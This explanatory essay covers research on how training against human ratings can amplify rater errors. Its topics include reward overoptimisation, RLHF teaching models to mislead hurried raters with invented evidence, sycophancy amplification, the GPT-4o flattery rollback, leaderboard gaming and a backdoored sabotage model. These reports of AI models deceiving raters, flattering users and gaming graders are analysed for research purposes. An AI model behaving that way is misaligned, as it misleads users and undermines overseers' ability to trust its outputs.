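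Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead of a distant result, such as whether two friends are speaking again after a month rather than whether they are still friends in ten years. Medical researchers can measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks because long studies have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents heart attacks. For most of the advice people seek from chatbots, researchers would first have to find out which early signs predict the results that matter.

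## Training experiments: whether optimising for ratings widens the gap

A rater's error does limited damage if it only lowers one model's score in a ranking by a few points. It can do much more if developers train a model on the ratings, because training makes whatever raters overrate more common in its outputs. To test whether this happens, researchers optimise a model for ratings, or for a stand-in for them, and then judge it by a standard not used in training.

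### How optimisation magnifies an error

The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N drafts and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose that one draft in 50 cites invented studies, and that the reward model, trained on ratings from people who never check citations, always scores such a draft above one that doesn't. A user who gets a single draft sees invented studies 2% of the time. With the same reward model, choosing from 4 drafts raises the figure to 8%, and choosing from 64 raises it to 73%, because the chance that none of the 64 cites invented studies is only 0.98⁶⁴, or 27%.

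Answers can improve even as the error grows. Suppose instead that true quality u and shared error b vary independently from draft to draft, that each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model picks the draft with the highest sum. The draft it picks from 64 will score about 3.3 points higher than a typical one, and on average half of that lead will be true quality. A developer who trusted the ratings would therefore think the improvement was twice as large as it was.

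Researchers call it overoptimisation when training against a stand-in measure goes so far that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Raters increasingly overrate the chosen answer in both the invented studies and the bell curves, but only the invented studies are a case of overoptimisation. An experiment therefore has to measure quality as well as the gap between quality and approval.

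### Predicted approval and actual approval

The best-known curve of overoptimisation comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used RLHF, with ratings from paid labellers, to train language models at OpenAI to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion website. The training maximised

R = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model would write it. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's summaries is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the original and is zero if it has not changed. A smaller β lets training move the model further from the original to reach a higher score.

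Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with different values of β against an early version of their reward model. Labellers compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The reward model predicted that labellers would like the summaries more as the models moved further from the starting model. Labellers did like them more at first, but then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

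The difference between predicted and actual approval is the reward model's error in estimating apparent quality s. Neither kind of approval measures true quality u, so a made-up detail that labellers failed to catch would raise both. This is why Wentworth did not accept the study as a test of rater error.

The same reward model project shows how human ratings can reveal an error, in this case a reward model that favoured longer summaries more strongly than the people it imitated. Labellers edited some summaries to improve them. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the largest reward model tested on these edits preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while other labellers preferred it 76.4% of the time.

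Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in an earlier summarising project preferred summaries that copied from the original text, and that the trained model copied heavily. The labellers rated its summaries highly, but the researchers who read them thought they were fairly poor. For the new project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

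This small feedback loop worked because someone outside the pool of raters looked at the answers and disliked them. It could not have removed an error that the researchers shared with the raters.

### Replacing the raters with a model

Asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Because the gold model could score any answer instantly, they could track its scores throughout the optimisation.

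The gold score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-N selection, they found that the gain in gold score closely follows

gain = d(a − cd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. Early on, the gain grows in proportion to d. It peaks at d = a/2c, and at twice that distance it has vanished. Larger reward models held out longer before the gain turned into a loss.

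*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this setup is meant to simulate a reward model that imitates people. The gold model therefore stands in for the raters, and the experiment measures the same gap that Stiennon and colleagues measured, at far lower cost. However, it does not simulate raters who are wrong. A researcher could adapt it by adding a bonus to the gold model's scores for each citation in a response before the model labels the pairs, and then judging the trained language model by the original scores. This would show how training affects an error that raters share, but only an error that the researcher had invented and set the strength of.

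Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to the problem of mistaken raters in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the design that Wentworth praised. They trained a small language model on correct answers, which made it a competent but fallible supervisor, and had it label new questions. A much stronger model then learned from those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained the strong model directly on correct answers, to see how well it could do. The result is the share of the gap that the strong model closed despite its supervisor:

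share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the strong model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

The students generally outperformed their supervisors. When training also favoured its own confident answers, GPT-4 roughly matched GPT-3.5 on language tasks, although its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2. A strong model therefore does not necessarily learn all of its raters' mistakes, which supports Simplicia's optimism. The students did much worse at predicting people's choices between ChatGPT's answers, the setting closest to RLHF. Ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap in that setting, where the "correct" answers were themselves human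 preference ratings.

Burns and colleagues pointed out that the comparison with human raters may be too optimistic. A strong model may have trouble imitating a small model's mistakes but find human mistakes easier to imitate, because the text it learned from is full of them. The students were also trained only to imitate labels, whereas RLHF rewards a model for finding answers that the supervisor would wrongly approve.

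### Before and after RLHF, with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured people's errors on questions with known answers before and after the model's training. In a reading task, the model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two possible answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. It had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the correct answer. In a programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct if it passed every test (34 on average).

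Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, and reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers had dropped recruits who cheated, were careless or simply agreed with the model.

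The experiments used two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages and a general one trained on votes from Arena. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward's correlation with a rater's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters.

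| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, raters' accuracy fell below chance.

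The false approval rates compare the two models only on questions that both got wrong, so a change in the number of wrong answers cannot explain the rise. Judging by the sampling, each comparison probably rests on about 100 questions, so each increase is roughly three standard errors. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The raters did not try less hard either, since the readers used all of their three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

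The raters' comments suggest that RLHF made the reading model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the original often produced irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers in turn, which raters noticed. After RLHF, one rater accepted a wrong answer because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct", although the model had made up the statistics.

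The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had trouble following them and relied on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of a rater's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the official ones.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval increased far less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase in the main experiment.

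Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic had used a simple classifier on such activations to detect when a backdoored model, trained to sabotage programs whenever a certain trigger appeared, was writing faulty code. That classifier scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing. Wen and colleagues improved the method, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

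This result is a good reason not to test detectors only on models built to misbehave. It is less surprising than it sounds, because the backdoored model switches between two modes of behaviour and a classifier can detect the switch. A model that writes a program with an ordinary mistake may have nothing comparable to detect.

### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and became suspicious of it. When they reran the training for the reading task, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases. The critics went through the code and reported these problems:

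- The reward models never saw the passage. They scored the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way of checking it.
- The model in training saw only the opening of the passage, because the code cut it off at about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer.
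- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

When a model lacks the information needed to answer a question and the judge cannot check its answer, training can teach it little except how to argue. Chandna and colleagues therefore thought these problems had inflated the results, probably by a lot. They disputed that the experiment shows how much ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people, but not that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to do so.

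They corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. They also told the reward model which quotations came from the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen it stay near 50%. (A training curve in the same paper starts at 36% and ends at 70%.) The reward also rose, so the model was getting higher reward by answering correctly more often.

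To see which change mattered, the critics shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full passage contributes. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in their rerun of the original experiment. This does not fit their claim that the missing text was "entirely" responsible for the model's exploitation of the reward, because the exploitation disappeared even with the text still missing. The new model, the new prompts or both must have played a part, and the critics did not test them separately. They answered that the original result would be fragile whichever of these was responsible.

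The test is also narrower than the claim it addresses, because Chandna and colleagues counted the reward as exploited only if accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had mainly reported that approval rose while accuracy stayed the same, which could still happen with a model whose accuracy is near chance.

The critics also called their evidence partial and attributed this to a small academic budget, since each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They did not repeat the human study, retrain the task-specific reward model or correct the programming task. They thought the problems with the programming task were less severe and would have been somewhat surprised if those problems explained most of its result.

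### The reply, and what survives

A December 2025 version of the critique included a reply from the original team, who said they had meant the reward models to be flawed, to simulate flawed supervision, and had never prompted, trained or rewarded a model specifically to deceive people. They argued that a reward model without the passage is realistic because real raters with little time cannot check a long article. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, but accepted that leading laboratories probably have the resources to avoid this. They granted that intention is a matter of degree and that people could disagree about what counts as intentional.

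The reply's point about hurried raters is a good reason to leave the passage out of what the reward model sees, though the raters in this study could at least search the passage for a quotation. It doesn't justify shortening the passage for the model that has to answer.

The critics also complained that the paper mentions neither choice. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, so few readers would have learned much from it. Wen and colleagues had presented the work as a study of "standard, innocuous practices", and the critics are right about that description. The experiment is weak evidence about how often well-run RLHF has this effect.

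The human results are harder to dismiss, because nobody has found a fault in how Wen and colleagues collected the verdicts, and their raters did approve more wrong answers after the training. This outcome was not inevitable. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised too heavily against their reward model, people disliked the summaries it scored highly. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training against a reward that could not check facts produced arguments that also fooled people who had the passage in front of them.

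The unrealistic set-up also resembles some real requests. When a student asks for studies about standing desks, the chatbot may be unable to name any, and a reward model without a way to look things up cannot check whether a citation exists. Wen and colleagues created roughly this situation in a reading test, although they could have given the text to both the model and its judge. Their result is a poor guide to questions that a model can answer from the material it has, but a more plausible one when neither the model nor its judge can find the truth.

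The programming result holds up better than the others, but it has a different limitation. It shows that rewarding programs for passing a few easy tests produces programs that pass the few easy tests people write. However, the researchers used a reward rule they had designed to imitate raters, rather than a reward model trained on ratings.

Nobody has yet measured the false approval rate of the corrected reading model. It might have risen too, because training a model to give convincing arguments for right answers may also make its arguments for wrong ones more convincing. Even if it did, users could still be better off. Suppose raters approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, as with the task-specific reward, while accuracy improved from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run. The share of all answers that are both wrong and approved would fall from 21% to 18%, because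 there would be fewer wrong answers to approve.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks for a broader fault and concludes that RLHF systematically makes models indifferent to the truth of what they state. The paper adds less independent evidence than it might seem to, because its trained models are the Llama shop assistants from the study by Liang and colleagues. Those models learned from a language model's ratings instead of people's. The new tests can therefore show that the fault extends beyond one kind of shopping question, but they cannot show that human ratings would have caused it.

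### Training a model to agree

Sycophancy is useful for studying how errors in ratings carry over into trained models, because researchers can look for it in the ratings, the reward model and the trained model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic started with the ratings. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports, they found that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. They also found that optimising answers against a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others, and sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

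Wen and colleagues point out that in the part of that study where people judged sycophantic answers, the model that wrote the answers was instructed to deceive. People's verdicts therefore show that a well-written falsehood can win approval, but not that ordinary training produces falsehoods of that quality.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out exactly when training should amplify the fault. Take the formula for R given earlier, and imagine that training maximises it perfectly. The result is simple. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Now consider a question from a user with a false belief. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that endorse the belief, m₁ the average multiplier for those answers, and m₀ the average multiplier for answers that correct it. The share of answers that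 endorse the belief then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀)

If 20% of the original answers endorse the belief and have a multiplier of 1.5, and the rest correct it and have a multiplier of 1, then 27% of the answers endorse it after training. Cutting β to a quarter of its value raises the first multiplier to 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the share to 56%. This increase comes entirely from stronger optimisation, since the raters and the reward model are unchanged.

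If p is 0, the change is also 0, so this kind of training strengthens a habit the model already has but cannot create one. If a model reliably corrects false beliefs before RLHF, the rating error has very little effect on it. This gives some support to Simplicia's view that pretraining matters more than the small adjustment afterwards.

The exponential makes the outcome harder to predict from a mild test. A few endorsing answers with extremely high scores can dominate the average under strong optimisation even if they hardly affect it under weak optimisation. Sycophancy could therefore fall with light training and rise with heavier training on the same ratings.

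To see how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. This share was slightly higher when the user had challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

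Reward models thus favoured the correction on most questions but the error on a large minority. As the theory predicts, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This result was almost certain, because the researchers chose the answers with the same reward model whose preferences they had measured. A comparison of two existing models is more informative. The version trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the whole set of questions than the version trained without it.

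The experiment has a ground truth that the training did not use, as Wentworth demanded, and it does not depend on a shortened passage. It is weaker as evidence about human raters, because the researchers did not collect ratings of these answers and some public reward models learn partly from the judgements of other AI systems. A reward model could prefer agreement because raters like to see users agreed with, or because it fails to recognise the correct answer.

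The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop the amplification. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, and the penalty for a given question is

β × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example above, this cancels the extra multiplier of 1.5, and the share of endorsing answers stays at 20%. An earlier experiment, which the paper cites, found that a penalty on agreement does reduce sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Applying it requires a program that recognises when an answer endorses the user's view, as well as some way of knowing that the view is false. The program will make mistakes of its own, and a model trained against the penalty may learn to exploit them, for example by implying agreement that the program does not recognise.

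## Case reports from released systems

In April 2025, two companies had public trouble with preference ratings. Meta advertised its Llama 4 model with an Arena score that a different version had earned, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered people. Accounts of such episodes resemble case reports in medicine, which describe one patient in detail. They can prove that a failure is possible in a real product, but they can't show how often it happens, because people rarely write up releases that went well and unnoticed faults go unreported.

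### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

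Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

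OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, but a hypothetical example shows how changing them could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. If the thumbs signal's share rises to two-fifths, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour flattery even though users' preferences have not changed.

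Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the new version, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their behaviour with everyone else's. The measures, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, suggested that people liked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that several candidates had reached this stage. Four employees told them that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

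OpenAI's expert testers chat with each new model before launch and judge how it behaves. Several reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. It gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few testers' unease, and released the model.

The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the fault. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the reporters are right, people inside the company had found the fault, and the company went ahead because of the measurements.

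OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users immediately complained about unearned praise. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

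OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI was in effect admitting that it had given user approval too much weight, though it did not propose to stop using that measure.

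### Why this fault came to light

The episode supports both sides of the argument between Simplicia and Doomimir. User approval helped to train the model and then helped to justify its release, so it was a poor check on the training. The wider process, which included testers, public complaints and managers who read them, also failed at first, but it led the company to correct the update within days.

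The fault was easy to see. The person who asked about soggy cereal already knew the idea was bad, so the question worked as an informal planted-error test, and anyone who read the exchange could judge the reply. A user with a sincere business plan would have had more trouble recognizing the fault, because praise for a plausible but doomed plan looks much like praise for a good one, and the user may want to believe it.

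An A/B test can also miss a fault that users do notice, if it affects few conversations. Suppose that in 95% of conversations, users prefer the new version 55% of the time. In the other 5%, which concern personal decisions, the new version flatters users so badly that they prefer the old one 90% of the time. Users still prefer the new version in about 53% of all comparisons. OpenAI said afterwards that its A/B tests lacked signals detailed enough to show how sycophantic the model was.

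Public complaints are an imperfect standard too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's most vocal users, and nobody has published evidence that most users agreed with them. The case that the ratings were wrong is stronger where people had asked for an honest opinion, because false praise didn't give them what they wanted. For people who only wanted cheerful company, preferring HH may have been a matter of taste rather than an error.

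The quick rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company later disclosed that it had adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use, but said such adjustments were less effective than further training. GPT-5 replaced that model in August, more than three months after the rollback.

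OpenAI took days to remove the extreme sycophancy and months to replace the model that had the milder form. The delay had a different cause from the original mistake. By May the company knew about the sycophancy and had decided that the model's other strengths were worth keeping, so better ratings might not have changed the outcome.

Earlier signs came in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing secrets of the universe. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. The reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. These case reports have no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But an A/B test that counts thumbs-up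 and thumbs-down ratings and return visits might record a person in this state as a satisfied user.

### Sycophancy in later system cards

OpenAI now reports measurements of sycophancy that do not depend on what users like. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes a score for how sycophantic answers are in conversations resembling real ones, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster version 0.052, and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, the faster version gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

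The improvement is probably real, since it appeared in both kinds of test, though OpenAI called the figures from real users preliminary. Its size is less certain because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which means the model was trained to reduce the kind of behaviour the test measures. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term but warns that a model trained this way may learn to flatter without being noticed.

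Hill and Valentino-DeVries report on outside testing that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, done by Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford. The testers found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, but it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users disliked the change and called GPT-5 cold. OpenAI soon made it friendlier, adding touches such as "Good question". Its announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on the company's forum, said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In April the company had no such test to weigh against users' wishes. The commercial pressure continued, however. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users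 by 5% before the end of the year.

Later system cards test for related faults. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests of sensitive conversations, after more than 170 mental health experts helped the company improve ChatGPT's replies. Replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance among users under 18, on which the model did better than its predecessor. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases and warns that the results do not estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

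Reducing flattery can create the opposite fault. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" answers, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much. Measuring both is sensible because a developer who tracked only sycophancy could improve that score by making the model disagreeable.

### Llama 4 on Arena

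When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models, had scored 1417 on Arena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and its users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on Arena.

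Arena responded by publishing the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Arena said in a statement, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also changed its policies and added the downloadable version to the ranking.

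That version came 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality ratings, because the scores of neighbouring models often differed only marginally. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

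The votes may have accurately recorded what Arena's visitors liked, but a reader of Meta's announcement could easily have mistaken them for evidence about another version. The episode shows that adapting a model to voters can move it a long way up the ranking. Someone would have to audit both versions to find out whether voters chose worse answers, because the experimental version may have been more pleasant to use and just as accurate.

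### Picking the version that voters like

A company can benefit from errors in votes without training on them, by entering several versions of a model and publishing the one that wins. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions on Arena and published only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before Llama 4. They also found that Arena showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones, which gave the makers of proprietary models more data about voters' tastes.

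Part of the benefit of testing several versions and publishing the highest-scoring one is luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each one's score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, or about 20 points with 27 versions. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of votes, which can matter near the top of a close ranking. New votes on the published version would gradually correct the inflated score.

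If voters overrate some versions more than others, new votes would not remove the rest of the benefit. Picking the winner is then best-of-N selection among whole models instead of single answers.

Arena disputed the criticism. It replied that every company may submit more models for testing, and that a company which does so is not treating its rivals unfairly. This answers a complaint about fairness but leaves the problem of shared error untouched, since equal access would let every company select for the same weakness in voters. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, note that the extent of the problems Singh and colleagues raised is still under debate. (Their own subject is deliberate manipulation, such as casting dishonest votes to lift a chosen model, which is a separate problem from honest voters' mistakes.)

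Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. They also argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, so they have a stake in discounting high scores. A ranking inflated by private testing can still be informative, and voters may find a model's answers persuasive because they are correct.

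### How much still depends on preference

Votes still influence how AI models are evaluated and developed in 2026. Fleisig and colleagues write that rankings like Arena's are widely used in public leaderboards, research papers and companies' evaluations of their own products. They say these rankings influence which models people use and how much publicity, funding and ultimately revenue companies get. Arena's AutoEval extends the influence of past votes to models that few people have judged yet. Votes can also shape a product after its release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a component that chooses whether a fast or a slow model answers, and continuously trains that component on signals including which responses users prefer.

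Some evaluations have replaced casual voters with professionals. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared an AI's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which.

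Two of these graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. If their errors were independent, each grader would be right about 82% of the time, compared with about 66% for the experts who judged long research reports.

Expertise reduces some of the errors that ordinary voters make. A lawyer, for example, is more likely to spot a bad citation in a brief. But the graders' preferences still did not measure outcomes, since they saw the brief but not how a judge responded to it. Appearance could also still affect their choices. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1, the leading model at the time, did especially well on the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy.

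In training, the larger change has been towards rewarding answers that a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described this method in its 2025 report on its R1 model. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the model's code against tests. Neither check depends on a person judging whether an answer seems right, so a confident tone doesn't raise the reward. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek continued to use reward models meant to capture human preferences.

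Factual claims lie between these cases. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a language model with web access look for errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the language model tended to identify errors correctly where the people had not. By this measure, GPT-5's faster version produced 44% fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o. OpenAI judged the disagreements itself, but the result is encouraging for detecting faults like the invented studies in the standing-desk answer.

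Automatic checks can also miss errors, and OpenAI warns that reinforcement learning can teach models to trick fallible graders. It tested for this by asking models about images it had removed. OpenAI could recognize deceptive answers because it knew there was no image to describe. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive answers 87% of the time. GPT-5's reasoning version, which had been rewarded in training for admitting when a task was impossible, did so 9% of the time.

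No comparable check exists for much of what people ask. A program can confirm that a letter to a landlord cites a real law, but it can't confirm that the letter's tone will get the boiler repaired. After the April episode, OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Developers still have to rely largely on people's judgement to evaluate that advice.
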